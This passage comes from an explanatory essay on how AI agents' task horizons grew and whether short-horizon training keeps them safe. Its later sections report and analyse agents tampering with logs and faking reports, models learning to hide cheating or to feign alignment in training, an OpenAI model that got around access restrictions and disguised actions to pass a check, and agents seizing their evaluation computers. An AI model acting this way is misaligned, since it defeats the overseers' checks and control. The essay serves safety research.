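- agents had better tools, or used more computation while working.

Only the first requires the kind of training that Barak considered impractical.

Better base models can lengthen time horizons without any of the other changes. METR's long-run trend includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which developers trained only to predict text. But the timing suggests that something else also contributed after 2024. The horizon of OpenAI's models grew by less than half in 14 months, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. It then grew about 24-fold in the next 11 months, to about two hours for o3.

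OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, in the middle of the faster period. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning, or the longer reasoning it made possible, caused much of the acceleration, but weaker evidence that training on long tasks contributed. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on single answers of a few thousand tokens, with no tools. If OpenAI trained its first reasoning models in a similar way, the acceleration began with fairly short episodes, and the skills carried over to tasks with many actions. OpenAI has not published enough about their training to confirm this.

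By 2025, developers such as Moonshot were rewarding agents for the final result of complete search tasks, so longer episodes may explain more of the later growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the 2026 update, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. On that view, growth was fast because developers were raising their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base. The forecast is consistent with training on either long or short episodes, since both cost money.

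Better tools explain little of the growth in METR's series. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR ran most of the models with the same scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its turns. METR also tested some models with two scaffolds. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes with one and 57 with the other, and o3 had 116 and 119. Differences were larger on the old tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 and 164 minutes, but still small compared with the series' 200-fold increase.

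More computation during the task is harder to rule out. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to longer thinking, citing Ord's analysis. It describes this gain as hard to repeat because developers would need far more computer chips. But a one-off increase in thinking time cannot easily explain why horizons grew about 12-fold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, since both came after the first reasoning models.

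Training and thinking time are also hard to separate, because a model has to learn to use a long train of thought, as R1-Zero did when its answers grew longer during training.

METR's study of failures does not distinguish between the explanations either. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credit the growth partly to better reasoning, better use of tools and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent might learn to adapt to mistakes from long episodes, but the programming agent could also learn this in 20 actions, by writing a function, seeing it fail and repairing it.

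### Ord's half-life model

How quickly success falls with task length might offer a further clue. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, lowering its error rate is enough to lengthen its time horizon, and training on short tasks could do that. If it becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, it may have learned something specific to long tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's chance of failure is the same during each minute of human working time. If so, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work, and its 50 per cent horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. This is the earlier q^H example with H measured in minutes instead of steps.

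The model predicts every other horizon from the half-life:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

The 90 per cent horizon should be about one-seventh of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about one-seventieth. In METR's first measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80 per cent horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

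Later AI models fit the half-life model less well. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at 289 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes. Ord found the measured 80 per cent horizon only average and was puzzled by the gap between it and the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of almost four hours, but METR's figures imply about 70 minutes.

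Part of this gap comes from METR's method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the curve METR fits, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon and raises the 50 per cent one. When METR tried several other curves and corrected each for errors in task length, Claude Opus 4.6's 80 per cent horizon was between 17 and 20 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon, instead of about 10 per cent. This is still well below the 32 per cent that the half-life model predicts.

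Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, tried a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives Ord's half-life model. If κ is less than 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and a value of about 0.37 for people. With a κ of 0.6, an agent that passes half of one-hour tasks would pass 35 per cent of two-hour tasks, compared with 25 per cent in the half-life model.

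This persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he added that κ had changed little as models improved. The improvement came from a change in λ, which lowered the failure rate throughout the task. A general gain in accuracy would produce this pattern, whether it came from better base models or from training on short tasks. Training on long episodes could also produce it.

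### Harder tasks and repeated attempts

The failure rate may only appear to fall, because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, but at every task length, half the tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent would pass 53 per cent of one-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched this result would imply a pass rate of 28 per cent on two-hour tasks. The agent would instead pass 44 per cent, because nearly all of its successes at both lengths would be on tasks with the ten-hour half-life. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

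There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of them. So GPT-5's failures depended heavily on the task. A model with this pattern can lengthen its horizon by learning the skills that the failed tasks require, and it may be able to learn some of them without long episodes.

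Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot show whether an agent becomes more reliable during a task. If the fitted 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, the curve could come from a mix of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant failure rate. Claude Opus 4.6 easily meets this condition. The same curve could even come from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

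Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether agents' failure rate changes as they work. If the failure rate stays constant within every task, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once, because both require two hours without a failure. If agents become more reliable as they go on, the second hour of a longer task is safer than the first, so passing the one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a task of more than two hours once. If they become less reliable, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours.

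In METR's newer data, Zhao's estimate for the leading models corresponds to a task of about 86 minutes. No model's results clearly show a falling failure rate, and the results for five leading models in the older data suggest a rising one. A rising rate would fit an agent whose early mistakes cause trouble later.

The evidence for a rising rate is fragile, though. It disappears in the newer data if the analysis includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Zhao also has to assume that attempts at a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Difficulty for an AI system might grow faster than the time a person needs. To check this, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task, as Kim and colleagues did with Sudoku.

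The fall in success with task length does not show how developers trained the models. It is also poor evidence that agents have learned to become steadier during long work, or that they fail only because small independent errors accumulate.

### The exchange under *A Bear Case*

The dispute about lengthening training tasks was clearest in 2025, on the forum LessWrong. Thane Ruthenis had argued in *A Bear Case* that known methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence. He expected reinforcement learning to make language models reliable in some fixed environments but not outside them. He wrote that real agency requires staying on target even when a problem has become far more complex than anything the model memorised in training. He thought models were still as bad at this as in the days of GPT-3.5.

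A commenter disagreed, saying that models had been getting better at long tasks for several years and that training in many varied environments would teach skills that carried over to new ones. The sceptical replies appear to be by Ruthenis, since their writer defends the post's wording as his own.

Ruthenis expected some of this transfer, but only up to a fixed horizon. He drew a comparison with reasoning models, which he would have expected to learn a compact method for reasoning productively for any length of time. Instead, developers seemed to need a larger training effort for each extension, as from o1 to o3. In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, he predicted that more training would likewise let agents manage only slightly longer tasks, and that the computation required would grow steeply, perhaps exponentially.

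The commenter then said developers might double both the number of training problems and their average length every six months, which amounts to a curriculum.

Ruthenis predicted that this would "somehow not work" beyond some level of complexity. He thought that language models represent a problem as overlapping learned templates, and that long tasks require a different kind of internal representation. If the model never happens to form that representation, training can't reinforce it, even with a curriculum.

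The commenter argued that long training tasks are useful because they teach skills that nobody knows how to score directly. To prove a theorem that requires months of exploration, a model would have to learn which lemmas (minor results used in larger proofs) are worth proving. It may never learn this from proving a list of short lemmas.

The sceptical answer was that the model could not get started. If it chooses subproblems badly, almost none of its attempts will reach a proof, and a developer might have to sample a million attempts of a million tokens each, a trillion tokens in total, to find one success to reward. Another reply was that even very small language models solve a surprising number of maths problems given 10,000 attempts. A series of gradually harder problems might therefore draw out much more ability than a model's ordinary answers suggest.

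This is the same coverage problem, and a curriculum avoids it only if each stage gives the model a reasonable chance of succeeding at the next.

METR's data suggest that this chance was better than Ruthenis supposed. On the curve fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in METR's first study, the pass rate falls from 50 per cent on one-hour tasks to about 19 per cent on four-hour tasks and 11 per cent on eight-hour tasks. At these rates, most groups of 16 attempts would include a success. The rates are averages, and the model never passes some tasks, but a developer could start with the others. The data don't support the same conclusion about the months-long theorem, because no task in METR's suite is close to that length.

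### How the forecasts turned out

Agents' task horizons have grown faster than METR's original long-run trend predicted. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the horizon should have reached about 3.3 hours by February 2026. The measured value was 12 hours, and even the lower estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes is well above the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, reports that forecasts of software skills made in early 2026 looked much too conservative almost immediately. The old trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but METR had already measured at least 16 hours by May.

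Ord's half-life model implied that the 80 per cent horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50 per cent horizon did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes at 50 per cent in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes at 80 per cent a year later. The prediction was correct partly because two errors roughly cancelled out. The gap between the two horizons was larger than Ord had predicted, but horizons also grew faster than the seven-month doubling he had assumed.

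Ord's figures for higher reliability remain untested. He now calls the 99 per cent horizons deeply uncertain, because the curves that METR and Hamilton use fit the data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 at that level. METR estimates that measuring these horizons would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. Even the 80 per cent horizons change about tenfold depending on whether they describe a typical task of a given length or the average over all such tasks, according to Zhao's summary of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026).

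In the LessWrong exchange, the commenter was right that agents would soon handle much longer tasks. Doubling every six months would have quadrupled task length in the year to February 2026, and METR measured a 12-fold increase. But the forecast was about the length of training tasks, which the leading developers do not publish. Academic experiments such as *h1* and *KLong* show that gradually lengthening training tasks can work on a much smaller scale.

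Ruthenis's expectation of only slight progress was wrong for the tasks that METR measures. He had argued in advance that these tasks are too clean to require real agency, and METR agrees that agents do worse on messier ones. That limits how much the growth proves, but it does not justify a forecast that software agents would improve only slightly. It is still unclear whether costs rise steeply, as he claimed. Developers have been spending far more on reinforcement learning, so horizons could have grown this quickly even if each extension cost much more than the last. The post forecasting slower growth once spending levels off relies on a similar assumption, and METR's suite can no longer measure the best models well enough to test it.

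The part of Barak's 2022 forecast about what agents can do should be judged separately from the rest. The growth in agents' time horizons does not count against that part, because it allowed for long-running agents. The growth would have refuted only the stronger claim that agents would remain unable to do long tasks because nobody could train them on such tasks.

His record on how developers build agents is mixed, as their published recipes have shown. Agents do mostly work in small steps that people can follow, but this is the easiest part of his forecast to satisfy, since almost any programming agent writes some code, runs it and reads the result. METR's series cannot show whether he is still right about day-long tasks.

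## Whether agents built from short-horizon skills would be safer

Barak and Edelman's forecast that agents would be assembled from pieces was also reassuring. If each piece learns only from quick rewards, the agent might have no long-term goals of its own, and people could check its work piece by piece. Developers now often reward agents for complete tasks as well, but for safety's sake they could still use only quick rewards, even if the agents performed somewhat worse.

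### The case for short-horizon parts

One participant listed practical advantages of modular AI in the discussion below *Mechanism 1*, a 2022 comment on the essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A developer can train and test each module separately. Each module is less intelligent than the whole system, and so less likely to deceive anyone. People can also monitor the messages between modules. In the programming example, a person could read the planning module's message to the coding module with instructions on which database to use, while a single network could make the same choice without writing down why.

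Short-horizon rewards also remove an incentive to undermine later tests. Suppose that at action 50 the programming agent can switch off some error reports, which would make the final tests at action 2,000 miss a fault. An outcome reward reinforces this, because episodes that include it pass more often. If the developer rewards each action only for what happens in the next 20 actions, the final pass can't reinforce switching off the reports.

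A method called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) applies this idea to a single agent. An overseer rates each action as the agent takes it, according to how promising it looks. If rᵢ is the immediate reward for action i and aᵢ is the overseer's rating, the two kinds of training give the action these weights:

ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_H

MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

One of MONA's developers explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent trained this way has no incentive to take steps that would let it cheat later, unless the overseer approves of those steps. It can still cheat within a single step, for example by misleading the overseer about what that step does. MONA may also make the agent less capable, because a good design decision earns no credit if the overseer doesn't see the point of it, even when it would have led to success.

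An agent whose only goal is to get good immediate ratings could still do long-term work. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but doesn't know how. An AI system suggests the next steps, and its only goal is a high rating for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps, the system's best strategy is to suggest them. If the person is a poor judge, the likely result is a plan that looks good and fails, rather than a plan for the AI system to take power.

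Carlsmith admits that some important tasks may be too hard for people to check, and that developers may be unable to control which goals a model learns. He also worries that someone could easily give long-term goals to a system that lacks them, or that direct training on long tasks would work better. But he thinks much safety research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments, doesn't need AI with long-term goals.

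### Tampering that comes to light late

Christiano agreed that AI systems would probably be best at short, well-defined decisions, and that a deliberate focus on them could postpone the most serious dangers. But he described two ways in which training on short tasks could still produce long-term goals. One begins with a company that wants an AI system to write good software:

1. The company could have people judge the code on paper, but it learns more by running the code and watching what users report in the first hour.
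2. Rewarding good measurements also rewards code that hides problems, alters logs or fakes user reports.
3. Weeks later, the company discovers some of this tampering and trains the system not to do it.
4. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn not to tamper in any way that the company would catch later.

A system that learns to avoid getting caught has to think weeks ahead, even though each task lasts only an hour, so it now has a long-term goal that nobody wanted. But a penalty that arrives weeks after the action is itself a long-horizon reward, which weakens this objection to short rewards. The company could avoid such penalties by never training on faults it discovers late, but it would then have to leave a known fault in its product or remove it some other way.

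Christiano added that selection could have the same effect without any such training. Suppose that 5 of every 100 AI systems at a company have long-term goals and behave well for now, while the other 95 tamper whenever it helps in the short term. If the company catches and withdraws half of the tampering systems each month, about 3 of the 95 remain after five months, and the 5 with long-term goals are then the majority.

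In 2022, Christiano "wildly" guessed a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He gave no separate figure for the further step from tampering to long-term goals.

Edelman objected that this scenario requires companies to ignore a danger they have been warned about. He thought hiding nearly all the effects of tampering would be hard even for a superhuman system, and he expected the discovered failures to alarm people. He also thought a company with a misaligned system, one with aims its developer did not intend, would suffer much of the harm itself, as it would with a dishonest employee.

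Christiano agreed that companies would notice the trouble, but he worried that they could quickly train away any problem common enough to reduce their profits, and that this might teach the system to hide the problem better. Another commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each user gets rid of an immediate problem but a worse one develops later.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reports that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. This supports his prediction that penalties can teach concealment. But it is weak evidence that penalties create long-term goals, because a model can hide its cheating better within an hour-long task without planning any further ahead.

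### A long-term goal that survives training

In Christiano's other route to long-term goals, a model happens to acquire one during training. If the model understands that training could change this goal, it has a reason to do well on every task to prevent that. Nearly any long-term goal would give it this reason, whereas few short-term goals lead to such consistently good results. Training on short tasks could therefore favour long-term goals, and behavioural tests might not reveal them, because the model would behave well whenever it thought it was in training.

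Christiano called this speculative but plausible. In 2022 he estimated about a 25 per cent chance that it would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

If a model would do well in training to protect its goal, shortening the rewards does not remove the danger, because the model can do this on tasks of any length. Dividing the agent into parts would help only if each part were too limited to reason about its own training. In Moonshot's swarm, the helpers are copies of a large general model, so they are not limited in this way.

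Edelman thought predictions about which goals training favours were probably very inaccurate, because no existing system was similar enough to serve as a comparison. He also argued that long-term goals would have to emerge extremely consistently to refute the essay, which relies on people having many short-term AI systems to help them. He suggested that if a system kept its goals in a separate component, developers might be able to train that component against long-term goals. Another participant asked how this would work, and whether he meant a system designed that way or one that developed such a component by itself.

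A reply, apparently from Christiano, agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous and more likely. But it might be hard to tell deceptive models from ones that simply seek reward. If the reward-seeking models kept tampering and developers discarded them, the deceptive ones would be left.

There is another reason to doubt that long-term goals would develop gradually. A model with slightly longer-term goals would sometimes give up immediate reward for them, but might not yet plan far enough ahead to find a benefit in deceiving its developers. Training would then make its goals shorter-term again. This process would not prevent a model from acquiring a long-term goal all at once, for example by imitating a character from its training text.

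### A little end-to-end training

Christiano was also the commenter who expected a little end-to-end training to leave an agent working mostly in small, human-like steps. He described two ways in which even this could go wrong:

- The model may already know things that people can't follow. A little training might be enough for it to start using this knowledge, without any visible change in its plans.
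- The agent may find a successful strategy that people dislike. If developers penalise steps in the plan while still rewarding success, they will probably teach it to disguise the strategy.

Christiano wanted AI companies to agree that penalising the steps of a plan while rewarding its success was unacceptable.

He thought long end-to-end training might be very expensive, but that expense protects people only from behaviour a model would have to discover during training. A very small update may be enough to bring out behaviour the model already knows, as in Morris and colleagues' mathematics experiments. If a small update can make a capable model good at long tasks, a small update might also change what it tries to achieve.

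Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction between small and large amounts of reinforcement learning in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He thinks a small amount mostly brings out a character the model has already learned from text. He expects enough training on tasks that influence the world over long periods to produce agents that consistently pursue long-term goals. An AI chief executive, for example, would do better by acquiring resources and influence, so training would reward it for doing so.

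In early 2024, Hubinger gave this scenario a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic, the highest of his three reasons to worry about what models learn from training. In November 2025 he still considered it the most concerning, but wrote that developers had barely encountered it because they did little training of this kind. He also reported that Anthropic's ordinary training environments had already produced seriously misaligned behaviour in models that learned to cheat on their tasks, so avoiding very long tasks is not enough to make training safe.

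### From quick feedback to slow tasks

Skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones to some extent, as the Sudoku experiments showed. It is less clear which aims would carry over with them. Christiano discussed this with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, before Barak and Edelman's essay.

Ngo argued that the slow version of a task is usually a different task. Reducing reported crime over the next 100 minutes, for example, has very little to do with reducing it over a year. He therefore doubted that an agent would carry over a narrow aim such as "reduce crime reports" from fast tasks to slow ones. Its many training tasks would have instruction-following in common, so he expected it to keep following instructions on slow tasks, with no particular bias towards results that are easy to measure.

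Christiano replied that an agent might instead learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly, since high ratings were also common to the training tasks. On most short tasks this agent would behave as if it were following instructions, and it would earn more reward whenever the person could be fooled. On a year-long project, it would try to make the work look good, whereas an agent that had learned to follow instructions would try to do the work well.

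Ngo found this more plausible than the narrow aims he had first argued against. But he thought instructions would be easier to learn from, because the agent sees them and may never see its ratings. He also thought the agent would be bad at fooling people for most of its training. He described his intuitions as very fuzzy.

The two also disagreed about the cost of long-horizon training. Christiano gave roughly even odds that measuring consequences over useful periods would be far too expensive for training. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. A month is more than a million times as long as a second, while two years is only 24 times as long as a month, so he thought that if training could cover the range from a second to a month, extending it to two years would be a small step.

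Ngo doubted that long-horizon training would change an agent's motives much. An agent must already have robust motives to reach a reward that arrives months later, and he expected there to be too little long-horizon training to reshape them. Christiano thought a very small amount of data might be enough if the model already understood the world and training only had to select a motive.

Their exchange also suggests a way to use late evidence without the penalties in Christiano's tampering scenario. A developer can keep it out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy a model. This check can be far more thorough because it doesn't have to be repeated for every training example. One participant guessed it could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Ngo thought an agent would not learn to game a test it had never trained on. Christiano expected developers to look for training methods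 that produced good results on these tests, which would gradually make the tests part of the selection process. Ngo considered that pressure weak because each round of trial and error might take a year.

### Longer training episodes

Carlsmith examines whether training on longer episodes makes long-term goals more likely. He uses "episode" for the period whose consequences can affect the model's training, and a beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after that period. He worries most about scheming, in which a model does well in training so that it can gain power later and pursue a beyond-episode goal.

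If episodes last a month, a model that wants only reward has a reason to help seize control of the reward process, provided this would get it more reward within the month. It therefore behaves more like a schemer than a model with five-minute episodes would. But training cannot directly reward the model for caring about anything after the month ends, and it penalises any model that openly gives up reward for a benefit after that point. Carlsmith points out that the same is true whether episodes last five minutes or a year.

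He still thinks that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. The model gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences, so if it acquired a long-term goal by accident, it would already have the habits and knowledge to pursue it. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about the next year might start caring about the indefinite future.

Short episodes don't rule out long-term goals either. Waiting a year to see how each decision affected profits would make training far too slow, so a company might reward an AI system every day for decisions that seem likely to raise next year's profits. If this works, the system will aim to raise next year's profits even though every episode lasts a day. The daily ratings may also miss harm that would become obvious after three years, so the company could teach the system the wrong long-term goal.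 MONA carries some of the same risk because it also rewards an agent for how promising its actions look.

Developers often want models to care about distant consequences. As Carlsmith notes, a model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't explode for ten years. A model with no concern for the long term would therefore also be unsafe, and developers would have to teach models to care about the long term without giving them a reason to seek power.

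Rohin Shah, who leads advanced AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is less worried about long-term goals. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself, he guessed that developers might in future use reinforcement learning on episodes of "a week or a month at most". He expects such training, by default, to teach models to cheat for a high score within that period, rather than to pursue ambitious goals that would require taking over the world. He accepts that short-term deception could generalise to longer tasks, but sees no good reason to expect it. He did not disclose how long Google DeepMind's episodes are.

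### Evidence from long-running models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model trained for long-running tasks. When the model reached a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually stopped. In one case, it got around a restriction on outside access and published its results where it had been told not to. In another, it disguised what it was doing to get past an automated check. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused internal access to the model.

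OpenAI found that each of an agent's actions could look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. This weakens the argument that people can make an agent safe by checking its work piece by piece. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the agent's work as a whole and can pause the agent and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replays could not reproduce the original situations exactly, so the test was limited.

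At least three things could explain the model's behaviour. It may have been more capable than earlier models, and so better at finding ways around restrictions. Training on long tasks may have taught it to persist. It also worked for longer, which gave it more chances to misbehave. If an agent had a 0.01 per cent chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, about 0.2 per cent of its 20-step tasks would include at least one such action, compared with about 18 per cent of its 2,000-step tasks, even though its behaviour at each step was the same.

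OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long episodes, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This part of the problem was a failure of memory, which a developer can correct without changing the model's goals. OpenAI did not disclose how long the training episodes were or what it rewarded, so we cannot tell from its account how much of the behaviour came from training on long tasks.

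A more serious incident in 2026 is also hard to attribute to long training episodes. Agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano argues that the incident unfolded much as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles or aim for complete control. If so, agents can do serious damage while pursuing a short-term goal such as a high test score. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports his warning that the harm could become irreversible with very powerful systems trained on a broader range of tasks. His warning does not depend on training with longer episodes.

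None of these accounts compares models that differ only in the length of their training episodes. The closest experiments are the MONA ones, which vary how far into the future rewards count. They used language models on two-step tasks and simpler agents on longer grid-world tasks, where an agent could tamper with a sensor. AXRP's guest says the method prevents cheating that takes several steps to set up. This is evidence that distant rewards can teach such cheating, but the tasks were far simpler than a day of programming.

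Researchers could test this more directly by training copies of one capable model on the same long tasks and changing only how far ahead each copy's rewards count. They would then compare equally skilled copies on both short and long tasks. If all the copies misbehaved more on long tasks, task length would be a likely cause. If copies with more distant rewards misbehaved more on tasks of the same length, that would be good evidence that long-horizon training makes agents less safe. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that researchers were probably just becoming able to study the problem by deliberately training models to have it.
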